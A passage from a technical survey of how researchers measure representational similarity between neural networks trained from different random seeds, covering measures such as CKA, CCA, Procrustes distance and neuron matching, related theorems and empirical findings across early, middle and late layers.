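Ding and colleagues compared a handful of measures on two kinds of network. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. The benchmark has six tests. In two of them, the networks differ only in random seed, and a good measure should give lower similarity to pairs whose accuracy or individual outputs differ more. Three others use groups of networks trained differently, on partly random labels, on data with artificial clues that give away the answer, or on inputs altered to varying degrees. A good measure should score pairs within a group as more similar than pairs from different groups. In the last test, similarity should fall as layers within one network get further apart.

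No measure ranked first in all three domains. On average across the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which compares each input's sets of nearest neighbours in the two layers, did best for images, although researchers rarely use it. Procrustes was consistently in the top half.

The test of individual outputs is the closest to the question of seeds. These are its rank correlations for one network of each kind, where a positive number means that pairs with less similar representations also gave more different outputs:

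| Measure | GraphSAGE (graphs) | BERT (text) | ResNet18 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Procrustes | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| SVCCA | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| PWCCA | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |

For BERT, the pairs of networks that PWCCA scored as more similar tended to disagree more. CKA's correlations were all positive when the target was individual outputs, but its correlation for BERT was −0.06 when the target was the difference in accuracy. These numbers are fairly uncertain, because ten networks give only 45 pairs and each network appears in nine of them.

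Even preprocessing changed the results. Two of the 24 measures are versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they first scale the layers to the same size, and they did well on different tests. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) also found that no single measure was adequate for comparing either vision models or regions of the human visual cortex. Combining several measures recovered the known groupings better than using any one of them.

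### Nearly the same outputs from different representations

A better measure might correlate more closely with behaviour, but any measure can do so only up to a limit. Klabunde and colleagues explain in their survey that networks with different outputs must have different representations somewhere, unless the difference comes from their final classification layers, but networks with the same outputs can still have different representations.

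Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved a strong version of this. They studied models that map each input x to an embedding vector f(x) and each possible label y to a vector g(y). The probability of label y given x is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). Many image classifiers and language models work this way. In a language model, the labels are words or pieces of words.

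If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, an earlier theorem guarantees that their embeddings differ only by an invertible linear map. Nielsen and colleagues asked whether nearly the same probabilities guarantee nearly the same embeddings, up to such a map. They measured closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs:

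KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), summed over the labels y

The divergence is 0 when the two models agree exactly. Nielsen and colleagues proved that it can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to matching the models' embeddings.

Their proof rearranges the labels, and four labels in a plane are enough to show how. Let the label vectors of two models point in these directions:

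| | Cat | Dog | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
| Model B | 0° | 180° | 90° | 270° |

Every label vector has length r. Every image's embedding has length 1 and points in the direction of the correct label. For a picture of a cat, model A gives probabilities in the proportions eʳ for cat, 1 for dog, 1 for truck and e⁻ʳ for ship. Model B gives the same proportions with dog and ship exchanged. The KL divergence between them, which is the same for all four kinds of picture, is

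KL = r(1 − e⁻ʳ)/(eʳ + 2 + e⁻ʳ)

This is 0.13 when r is 3, 0.015 when r is 6 and 0.00007 when r is 12. As r grows, both models assign almost all the probability to the right label and differ only in how they divide the rest. But the embeddings do not depend on r. Cats and ships lie in opposite directions in model A and at right angles in model B, and no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other. With equal numbers of each kind of picture, mean CCA and linear CKA are both 0.5 at every value of r.

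Nielsen and colleagues simulated a more extreme case. As they increased the length of the label vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. Two models can also have embeddings this different when both are arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss.

To see whether training produces anything similar, they trained ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional embeddings. The images of each class formed a cluster, and the order of the clusters sometimes changed between runs. In one run, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. These two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55.

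The mechanism resembles the one in the proof, but the experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem. The KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, larger than at any point in the simulation, so their outputs differed even though their losses were similar. Two dimensions also limit how many of the ten classes can be neighbours of one another, in a way that hundreds of dimensions would not.

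The theorem holds partly because KL divergence weights each label by its probability, so disagreement about unlikely labels hardly counts. Nielsen and colleagues defined another distance, based on differences in log-probability, that gives unlikely labels their full weight. They proved that closeness by this distance limits how different the embeddings can be. On synthetic data, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations. The CIFAR-10 networks' outputs were too far apart for this result to limit the difference between their embeddings. The fine detail of a network's outputs may therefore constrain its representation even where its most likely answers do not.

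### Which solutions fix the representation

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied the same gap in linear networks, where they could describe every solution exactly. Their simplest example has two inputs, one hidden neuron, one output and a single training example. If a and b are the weights from the inputs x₁ and x₂ to the hidden neuron, and c is the weight from the hidden neuron to the output, then the output is c(ax₁ + bx₂).

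Suppose the training input is (1, 0) and the target is 4. The network fits this example perfectly whenever ca = 4. The weight b can be anything because the second input is 0. The hidden neuron's activation for this input is a, which can be any number except 0 as long as c = 4/a. The training task alone therefore barely constrains the hidden representation.

Further demands on the network might narrow the choice, and in this small case it is possible to check them one at a time:

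- Good performance on new data does not fix a. If the network must also give the output t for the unseen input (0, 1), it needs cb = t, and b can adjust to suit any a and c.
- Resistance to noise in the inputs does not fix it either. Noise of variance σ² in each input adds σ²(c²a² + c²b²) = σ²(16 + c²b²) to the expected squared error. Setting b to 0 minimises this, whatever a and c are.
- Resistance to noise in the weights does fix it. Noise of variance s² in each weight adds s²(a² + c²) + s⁴. With ca = 4, the smallest value occurs when a and c are both 2 or both −2. The leading term is then 8s², compared with 17s² when a is 1 and c is 4.

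Only the last demand determines the hidden activation, apart from its sign. Braun and colleagues proved the general version for two-layer linear networks of any size. The solutions most robust to weight noise have a Gram matrix that depends only on the training data, so their representations agree up to a rotation or reflection. The same is true of the solutions with the smallest possible weights, although their Gram matrix is generally different.

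Other solutions can take almost any shape. Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the hidden representations of a set of items into the outline of an elephant without changing the network's outputs. They then rearranged the hidden activations of a ReLU network that recognises handwritten digits, so that the activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants while every image in the training set kept its predicted class.

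This freedom makes similarity scores hard to interpret. When Braun and colleagues moved at random through the solutions of a linear network, RSA scores between unconstrained solutions varied unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. How well one network's activations linearly predicted another's depended more on the type of solution than on the function it computed.

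Braun and colleagues chose their solutions and did not study which ones training reaches, so none of this shows how different networks trained from two seeds end up. They note that gradient descent, the usual training method, may favour solutions with small weights. If so, the training procedure would determine whether representations from different seeds match up to a rotation, as in the linear autoencoders that Shi and colleagues studied.

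### How much the outputs themselves differ

Checking a similarity score against behaviour requires knowing how much behaviour varies across seeds, and accuracy hides much of that variation. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared pairs of networks that had different training histories but went through the same final phase. Afterwards, the two groups averaged 98.6 and 98.5 per cent accuracy, but paired networks gave different answers to 2.7 per cent of the inputs. With these error rates they could disagree on at most 2.9 per cent, so they seem to have made almost entirely different mistakes. Their representations also remained measurably different.

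Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the variation in language models directly. They took five seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and computed the KL divergence between the seeds' predictions for the next token. They did this at many points in training and found four phases:

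1. Until about step 16, all the models predict every token with nearly equal probability, and their differences barely change.
2. From step 16 to about step 256, they learn how common each token is, and their predictions quickly become more alike.
3. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they start to use the preceding text, and their predictions move sharply apart.
4. After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again. The smallest models hardly do so, and finish about as far apart as they started.

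The models' loss fell throughout, so in the third phase the seeds moved further from one another even as they all moved closer to the true distribution of text. By the end of training, their predictions were similar for frequent tokens and for function words such as "the", but further apart for rare tokens than before training.

Fehlauer and colleagues compared only outputs, so their results cannot show whether representations diverge and reconverge at the same times as outputs do. But the results undermine the idea that copies of a language model trained from different seeds share one behaviour that a similarity score can be checked against. A score could track the copies' agreement on common words and miss their disagreement on rare ones.

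Similarity can also fail to track performance when the amount of training data changes. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical networks on separate data samples. They measured alignment by how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicts its neighbours in the other. Alignment was lowest near the interpolation threshold, where a network has just enough capacity to fit its training examples perfectly.

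For a two-layer linear network, they derived the correlation between what the two copies learn. It depends on the signal-to-noise ratio S and on α, the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions:

correlation = S/(S + 1/(α − 1)) when α is above 1

correlation = αS/(S + 1/(1 − α)) when α is below 1

With S = 5, the correlation is 0.83 when α is 2 and 0.33 when α is 1.1. It falls to 0 at the threshold, where α is 1, and rises to 0.36 when α is 0.5. At the threshold, the network has to fit the noise in its sample exactly, and the noise differs between samples. ReLU networks and a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 showed a similar dip, but their alignment did not fall to zero.

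Test error peaks at about the same place, so alignment and generalisation are related. But the relationship does not hold across noise levels, so high alignment does not guarantee a good network. With plenty of data, linear networks trained at different noise levels had the same test error but different alignment. With very little data, the networks trained on cleaner data were better aligned but generalised worse. The study does not isolate the effect of the seed, because the two networks in each pair were trained on different data, and the CIFAR-10 pairs shared their starting weights.

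### What behavioural checks leave out

Researchers who compare representations for their own sake can reasonably reply that a representation can matter even when current behaviour does not depend on it. The fine-tuned BERT models behaved alike on ordinary sentences, but distances between their activations on those sentences helped to predict which models would fail on misleading ones. Ding and colleagues themselves argue against defining similarity as agreement on a few probes, because they may not capture all the differences.

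Networks with identical outputs can also differ in how well they tolerate noise in their weights. Braun and colleagues took digit classifiers trained from eight random starts and made altered copies that computed the same function, for example by adding neurons with no outgoing weight. When they added noise to the weights, most of the copies lost accuracy faster than the originals.

"What the networks do" might include how they would respond to further training. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, briefly tripled the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, at various points in the training of small transformers. The effect on test loss 500 steps later was highly reproducible for a given point in training but varied between points. Fifteen measurements of the weights, activations and gradients helped to predict the effect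 within a run, but did not demonstrably help to find a point in another run that would respond the same way.

Behavioural checks also depend on the tasks and inputs that researchers choose. Truong cites an objection by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues that any comparison of outputs covers only some inputs and may not hold for others. Klabunde and colleagues warn in their survey that easy inputs can make two networks seem more alike than they are. Truong also cites a 2021 argument by Elazar and colleagues that a successful probe shows that a layer contains some information but not that the network uses it. Several of the highest correlations in the study by Ding and colleagues rely on probes, so they connect similarity scores to the information available in a layer, which may differ from the information the network uses.

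Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define functional similarity relative to a task. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither contains information about the answer that the other lacks. If this holds for a detailed task, it also holds for any coarser one. For example, two layers with the same information about a dog's breed must have the same information about whether the breed is large, but layers with the same information about whether it is large may still differ in their information about the breed. Reconstructing the input is the most detailed task, so layers that are functionally similar for it are functionally similar for every task whose answer depends only on the input.

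Representational similarity in this sense is sufficient for functional similarity but not necessary. The guarantee holds only for layers with exactly the same information and for an ideal reader that can extract all of it. A CKA score of 0.9 offers no such guarantee, because the difference behind the missing 0.1 could be irrelevant to one task and decisive for another.

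## Which differences between two layers should count

Whether two independently initialised networks have learned the same representation depends on which differences between their layers we disregard. CCA is unchanged by any invertible linear map of a layer, CKA and Procrustes distance are unchanged by rotations and changes of overall scale, and neuron matching is unchanged by little more than reordering the neurons. Two layers can therefore count as identical under CCA but different under neuron matching.

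### The argument for ignoring every invertible linear map

A change to the next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear map of a layer's activations, leaving the network's outputs the same. Raghu and colleagues therefore wanted a measure that is unaffected by such maps and does not favour individual neurons. They also found signs that neurons are the wrong unit of comparison. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, they chose the 100 neurons that mattered most to the 20 leading SVCCA directions. Keeping only those neurons gave lower accuracy than keeping the 20 directions, so each direction seemed to involve at least five neurons on average.

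Nielsen and colleagues also argue that a natural measure should ignore such maps, because in their models identical outputs guarantee matching embeddings only up to such a map. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) extends this guarantee by showing that if two models' logits (their scores for each label before conversion to probabilities) are close enough, the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings must be high.

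The converse is false, because two models can have a mean canonical correlation of 1 for both their embeddings and their label vectors and still give different probabilities. For example, doubling every label vector is an invertible linear map, so the correlation stays at 1, but it can raise the probability of the likelier of two labels from 0.73 to 0.88. A linear map leaves the probabilities unchanged only if the next layer compensates for it, and we can't tell whether it does from a CCA score for one layer.

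### Why all sufficiently wide layers get the same score

Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure with this invariance cannot distinguish between very wide layers. Let X and Y be activation matrices with n rows, p columns and rank n, which requires p to be at least n. Suppose that s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for every invertible A and every layer Z. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z. The proof has four steps:

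1. The n rows of X are independent. Add p − n more independent rows, each at right angles to all the rows of X, to get an invertible p × p matrix X′. Extend Y to Y′ in the same way.
2. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This matrix is invertible because X′ and Y′ are, and X′A = Y′.
3. The top n rows of that equation are XA = Y.
4. Therefore s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

Centring makes the problem start with one fewer neuron, because each column of a centred matrix sums to zero, which limits the rank to n − 1. In the four-input example from earlier sections, three neurons are enough. Suppose one layer has columns 10u₁, u₂ and 0.1u₃, and another has columns 0.1u₁, u₂ and 10u₃. Input 1's nearest neighbour is input 2 in one layer and input 4 in the other, and linear CKA between the layers is 0.0003. Yet mean CCA is 1, as it would be for any two centred layers with three linearly independent neurons and four inputs.

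Real layers can be this wide. A convolutional layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 65,536 neurons when flattened, more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Kornblith and colleagues think it unnatural for a measure to need more examples than the network was trained on. Researchers who prefer CCA can avoid the problem by treating each position as a separate example, which leaves only 64 columns. So the theorem limits how CCA can be used, but it doesn't refute the claim that linear maps between layers shouldn't count as differences.

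### Training depends on scale

Kornblith and colleagues' deeper objection is that gradient descent treats a stretched layer differently from the original. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, show why. Suppose the inputs X pass through a first layer with weights W, giving Z = XW, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to Z. A training step with learning rate η changes W by −ηXᵀG, so

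new Z = Z − ηXXᵀG

The training inputs affect this update only through their Gram matrix, XXᵀ. Rotating the inputs leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, so if the starting weights favour no direction, rotated and unrotated inputs give the same distribution of training runs. Stretching the inputs changes the Gram matrix and so changes training.

If the inputs have at least as many features as there are examples, whitening the training and test data together turns the Gram matrix into the identity matrix, which makes every example equally unrelated to every other. Wadia and colleagues proved that a network trained on such data cannot generalise. CCA also whitens each layer before comparing it, so for the same reason it cannot distinguish between layers with at least as many neurons as there are examples.

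If a linear model starts with zero weights and is trained with squared error, then after time t its weight along a principal component with eigenvalue λ has reached a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of its final value. With eigenvalues of 100 and 1, the weight along the strong component has reached 95 per cent of its final value at t = 0.03, and the weight along the weak one 3 per cent. After whitening, the model would learn both at the same rate.

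This shows that scale affects what a network learns, but it doesn't show that scale affects what a trained network computes. Wadia and colleagues expect whitening to have little effect when examples far outnumber features, and a linear model trained to its unique optimum makes the same predictions with or without whitening. They also studied fixed inputs, whereas a hidden layer's activations keep changing while the layers above it learn.

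The case for counting scale is stronger if networks trained from different seeds learn the same scales. Kornblith and colleagues plotted CIFAR-10 test images by their first two principal components in a hidden layer, and the plots for two seeds looked alike. Clearer evidence comes from their translation models, in which each sublayer normalises its activations and then multiplies every channel by a learned number. Linear CKA correctly matched 78.6 per cent of sublayers across seeds before that multiplication and 95.6 per cent after it. Mean CCA, which the multiplication does not affect, matched 85.3 per cent in both cases. The learned scales therefore carried information about the sublayer that was consistent between runs.

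Whether scales recur can depend on the training procedure. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders by gradient descent without weight decay, and none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size reached a CKA of 0.99. With weight decay, pairs reliably reached that level when there were at least 4,096 training examples.

### Ignoring only rotations

A measure that ignores both rotations and the rescaling of individual features also ignores every invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues point out that this follows from the singular value decomposition, which splits any such map into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. CKA and Procrustes distance ignore rotations, so the only rescaling they ignore is a single change of scale for the whole layer.

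Linear CKA and Procrustes distance both use the singular values of XᵀY, but CKA adds their squares and Procrustes distance adds the values themselves. If two shared directions have singular values of 0.9 and 0.1, the stronger one counts 9 times as much in Procrustes distance and 81 times as much in CKA. Khosla and Williams (2023) note in *Soft Matching Distance* that the singular-value formula for Procrustes distance also works for layers of different widths.

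*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised layers limits how much linear readouts of the two layers differ on average over many possible tasks. This is a reason to care about distances even though a later layer could undo a stretch. The paper leaves open whether Procrustes distance is better than CKA, partly because researchers have not agreed on what "better" means.

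### Ignoring only the order of the neurons

Treating two layers as equivalent when they differ only by a rotation may be too permissive if a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. In a ReLU layer, the adjacent weights can compensate only for reordering the neurons and rescaling each one by a positive factor.

By this standard, measures that ignore rotations miss some differences that should count and register others that should not. Suppose we multiply the activations of layer X's weak neuron by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100. This is an exact symmetry of a ReLU network, but linear CKA between the old and new layers is only 0.02. Klabunde and colleagues note that a measure ignores exactly the ReLU symmetries if it first scales every neuron's activations to the same length and then restricts Procrustes matching to permutations.

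*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* reports evidence that ReLU gives individual neurons a special role. In a ResNet-50, rotating the axes reduced the share of units that responded to a recognisable concept. Rotation caused no such loss in two networks without a nonlinear function at that point. The researchers also stitched together 32 pairs of small CIFAR-10 networks trained from different seeds, using a connecting layer that could only reorder and rescale channels. For most layers, accuracy fell by less than about 10 percentage points, but an unrestricted linear layer did clearly better. The neurons of the two seeds therefore correspond to some extent, but one set is not just a reordering of the other.

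Khosla and Williams define the one-to-one matching distance as the smallest value of ‖X − YP‖ over all permutations P. For layers of different widths, they replace the permutation with soft matching, a transport problem. Each of the p₁ neurons in X distributes 1/p₁ of the total weight among the neurons in Y, and each of the p₂ neurons in Y receives 1/p₂. The best plan puts as much weight as possible on pairs of similar neurons, and the matching score is the average correlation across pairs, weighted by that plan.

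Soft matching avoids a fault in the simpler method of pairing each neuron with its best partner. Suppose two layers have three neurons each and nothing in common, and a third layer contains copies of all six. Best-partner pairing gives each small layer a perfect score with the large one. Soft matching gives each a score of 0.5, because half of the large layer's neurons have no counterpart in the small layer.

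They used the score to test whether networks trained from different seeds converge on the same axes or only on the same geometry. They took ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and gradually rotated one network's activations towards random axes. If the original axes were arbitrary, the rotation would make no difference on average, but the score fell steadily in both early and late layers. This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' earlier finding that neurons match less well in trained networks than in untrained ones, because the axes of two networks can be closer than chance and still match poorly.

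### Three measures on the same networks

In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) applied all three levels of strictness to the same networks. They trained pairs of ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19 classifiers from different seeds on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each pair of layers, they fitted an unrestricted linear map, a rotation and a permutation, then measured the correlation between the converted activations and the other network's, averaged over five-fold cross-validation. To save computation, they used only the centre position of each channel.

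The linear map always scored highest and the permutation lowest, but the rotation scored nearly as high as the linear map. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that most of the difference between seeds is a rotation, and that stretching adds little. This supports the claim that seeds agree up to a rotation, although a correlation score may depend mainly on the strongest directions and miss stretching in the weak ones.

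They also gave one network's neurons a random rotation before looking for the best permutation. The table shows the lowest and highest permutation scores over all layers:

| Network | Original axes | Randomly rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 0.25–0.75 | 0.22–0.69 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 0.25–0.83 | 0.24–0.83 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 0.28–0.77 | 0.24–0.66 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 0.27–0.76 | 0.23–0.68 |
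| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.20–0.72 | 0.15–0.58 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.23–0.79 | 0.14–0.74 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.29–0.75 | 0.18–0.60 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 0.29–0.80 | 0.17–0.56 |

The rotation lowered the score in almost every layer, so the seeds share axes to some degree. The largest reported difference, in an ImageNet ResNet18, is 202 per cent. This must be relative to the rotated score, which makes the original score about three times as high. Kapoor and colleagues interpret the permutation scores as showing a strong one-to-one correspondence between neurons. However, randomly rotated neurons still scored 0.56 to 0.83 in some layers (right-hand column), so a high permutation score can arise without any match between individual neurons, and the drop under rotation is better evidence of a match than the score itself.

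Corresponding layers still matched best under the stricter measures, even when the measure allowed only a matching of neurons. Kapoor and colleagues present this new result as an extension of earlier ones from measures such as CCA and SVCCA, but in Kornblith and colleagues' image networks those measures failed to find the right layers and CKA succeeded.

In vision transformers, by contrast, the permutation score was about the same before and after a random rotation, so the seeds shared no axes that the test could detect. Rotation again did nearly as well as an unrestricted linear map, both in these models and in 160-million-parameter Pythia language models. These results fit the view that the residual stream has no preferred axes. Neuron matching may therefore suit convolutional ReLU layers, while a measure that ignores rotations may suit the residual stream.

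Kapoor and colleagues also found that image networks reached nearly all their eventual Procrustes agreement within the first epoch, or pass through the training data, well before accuracy peaked. They attribute this early agreement to the images and architecture the networks share rather than to the solution they finally learn. They say the finding challenges Cao and Yamins's 2021 contravariance principle, which holds that a difficult task leaves networks less room to differ. They acknowledge that their measures might miss later changes.

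### Comparing more than two networks

Researchers who compare networks trained from many seeds often want a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Otherwise, two networks could both be close to a third but far from each other, which makes clusters of networks hard to interpret.

Using 1 − CKA as a distance violates the triangle inequality. Let A have the single neuron u₁, C the single neuron u₂, and B both neurons. Linear CKA is 0.707 between A and B and between B and C, but 0 between A and C. The two short distances are therefore 0.293 each, and their sum of 0.586 is less than the distance of 1 between A and C. Using the angle whose cosine is CKA fixes this, because the angles are 45, 45 and 90 degrees. The violation is worse with 1 − mean CCA, because both short distances are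 0 and the long one is still 1.

Such violations also occur in real data. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* reports them in 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and in about 10 per cent of 100,000 pairs of image networks, using a regularised version of the CCA distance. Switching to the angle changed how the brain regions clustered. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) uses the angle form of CKA to treat a network's successive layers as points along a path. The choice matters less for a single pair of seeds, since converting scores to angles never changes which of two pairs is more similar.

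### The sizes of distances and their order

Two layers can also agree on which inputs are close together but not on how far apart they are. Neighbour overlap measures the first kind of agreement. It is the fraction of each input's k nearest neighbours that the two layers share, averaged over all inputs. Shi and colleagues analysed how this differs from CKA. Any change to the distances that preserves their order leaves the neighbours unchanged but can lower CKA. In an extreme case, 1,001 inputs lie along a line in one layer, and a second, very wide layer keeps the order of the distances between them but makes those distances almost equal. Neighbour overlap is then 1, while CKA is close to 0.03.

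The opposite can happen when inputs form well-separated groups. Suppose two layers each have one neuron, with these activations for three cats and three ships:

| | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Cat 3 | Ship 1 | Ship 2 | Ship 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 101 | 103 |
| Seed 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 100 | 103 | 101 |

Linear CKA is 0.999 because both seeds separate cats from ships by the same distance. But no picture has the same nearest neighbour in both, so neighbour overlap at k = 1 is 0.

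Shi and colleagues derived an approximation that explains the difference. If two layers' squared distances differ by a small order-preserving distortion plus independent random changes, then

1 − CKA ≈ (loss from the distortion) + σ²/(2ς²)

where σ is the typical size of the random changes and ς is the overall spread of the squared distances. Random changes a tenth the size of the spread lower CKA by only 0.005. Neighbour overlap depends instead on how many inputs those changes carry into or out of the set of k nearest neighbours, which can be many if the inputs are tightly packed.

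Order-preserving distortions may matter less in practice than random ones. For 136 pairs of pretrained vision and language models, some disagreement remained after a linear adjustment of the squared distances, and allowing any order-preserving distortion explained almost none of it. Those models differ in far more than their seeds, so the result may not hold for two runs of the same network.

Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. With k fixed, an input's nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger set, so overlap requires agreement on finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues increased the set from 256 to 16,384 images with captions. At k = 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap between seeds of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model hardly changed. Agreement between these seeds therefore extends to fine distinctions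 between similar inputs, which a high CKA score alone could not have shown.

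## What has been found in early, middle and late layers

In image networks trained from different random initialisations, layers near the input are usually more similar across networks than later layers. A common interpretation is that all networks learn the same general features in their early layers and more specialised ones in later layers. But early layers may also look alike because the networks receive the same input, and the last layers may look alike because the networks are trained to reproduce the same labels.

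### Early layers

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and ten of the same design on CIFAR-100, then used linear CKA to compare layers at the same position. Networks trained on different datasets had similar representations in their early layers but not in their later ones. The similarity in early layers requires training, since scores between trained and untrained networks were much lower.

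One explanation is that every network learns detectors for edges and colours because they help with any task on photographs. Another is that early layers apply only a few steps to the image, so their representations still resemble the input and therefore each other. The untrained networks count against the simplest version of the second explanation, because their early layers are just as close to the input. But training could also tune both networks to the most common patterns in the images, whether or not those patterns help with classification. These patterns are probably much the same in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which come from the same larger collection of small photographs.

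A similar comparison exists for language models. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 copies of GPT-2 small, a 2019 design with 12 blocks of layers. There were five seeds for each of five kinds of text: English stories, Python programs, functions in the programming language C, and the same C functions as assembly code and as machine code. All the models then read the same 243 English sentences. The table shows how much higher linear CKA was between models trained on the same kind of text than between models trained on different kinds:

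| Block | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English models, compared with one another and with code models | 0.055 | 0.130 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.385 |
| All five kinds of text | 0.060 | 0.118 | 0.317 | 0.337 | 0.333 |

At block 0, two models trained on different kinds of text were almost as similar as two models trained on the same kind from different seeds. From block 4 onwards, the kind of training text affected similarity much more, as the dataset did in the later layers of the image networks.

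The agreement at block 0 may not amount to much, however. Parra also computed the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions hold a substantial share of a layer's variance:

participation ratio = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along principal component i. The ratio is k if k directions share the variance equally, and 1.02 for layer X from the earlier example. At block 0, its average ranged from 1.7 to 3.6 across the kinds of training text, compared with 83 for untrained models. The models' early agreement therefore mostly concerns two or three directions. One of these might simply reflect a word's position in the text, because each sentence followed the earlier ones on its topic.

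Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, compared networks given different inputs. They built pairs of artificial languages in which abstract symbols expand, level by level, into a sentence. The two languages in each pair had the same rules at the upper levels but different rules and symbols at the lower ones. A sentence and its translation therefore had the same abstract structure but no words in common. The researchers trained a separate transformer on each language and used nearest-neighbour measures to compare how the two networks represented translated sentences.

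Similarity was low near the input, highest in the middle layers and lower again near the output. The low similarity near the input is consistent with both explanations of early agreement. Early layers would differ here if they mostly copied their input, but also if they had learned useful features, because each language needs its own low-level features. The agreement in the middle layers cannot come from matching words, so it is good evidence that separately trained networks can recover the same abstract structure.

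Doshi and colleagues also explain why similarity should peak in the middle layers. The best possible predictor for these languages first works up from the words to the abstract symbols, then back down to the next word. If each layer performs one step, the middle layers hold the information that both languages share. The similarity calculated for such a predictor rose and fell with depth much as it did in the trained networks.

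### Later layers with true and shuffled labels

Image networks can fit randomly labelled training images, but only by memorising them. Morcos and colleagues used this to test whether networks that generalise to new images learn more similar representations than networks that memorise. They trained ten networks, each with 11 convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10 images. Five used the true labels, and the other five all used the same set of shuffled labels. All ten reached almost zero training loss.

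The researchers averaged each channel over all positions, removed low-variance directions and computed the PWCCA distance on the training images. They compared pairs of generalising networks, pairs of memorising networks, and pairs with one of each.

- In the early layers, all three kinds of pair were about equally similar.
- In the later layers, pairs of generalising networks were clearly more similar than pairs of memorising networks. Two memorising networks were no more similar to each other than to a generalising network.
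- At the output layer, the networks in each group agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, the generalising networks still gave similar outputs, but the memorising networks did not.

The similarity between early layers does not depend on the labels being meaningful, which helps narrow down the explanations above. The layers could share features that help to tell images apart for any purpose, as Morcos and colleagues suggest, or the similarity could come directly from the statistics of the images.

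In the later layers, two memorising networks that had learned the same labels were about as similar to each other as a memorising network was to a generalising one that had learned different labels. Fitting the same labels is therefore not enough to make the hidden layers agree. Generalising networks were more similar to each other, probably because real regularities in how the images relate to their labels leave fewer good solutions than memorisation does.

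Even among the generalising networks, the distance between networks stayed well above zero in the later layers. PWCCA and unweighted CCA showed the same broad difference between the groups, but only PWCCA showed the generalising networks becoming more similar in the last two layers.

### The last layers and shared labels

Any two networks with almost zero training loss must give nearly the same outputs for the training images, so agreement on those images is expected. Similarity at the output is evidence of shared learning only on data that the networks were not trained to fit, such as the test images.

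It is less clear how far the labels explain agreement in the layer just before the output. Kornblith and colleagues point out that networks trained from two seeds share roughly ten dimensions in the average-pooling layer, which matches the number of classes in CIFAR-10. This suggests that the networks agree mainly on how to separate the classes. They also found agreement within single classes, which is compatible with this explanation. For example, the direction that separates cats from dogs could also place the more dog-like cats closer to the dogs in both networks.

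Late layers also seem to depend more on the details of training. Kornblith and colleagues compared networks with and without batch normalisation, a step that standardises each channel's activations during training. The two kinds learned similar representations overall but differed most at the last convolutional layer.

### Wider networks agree more

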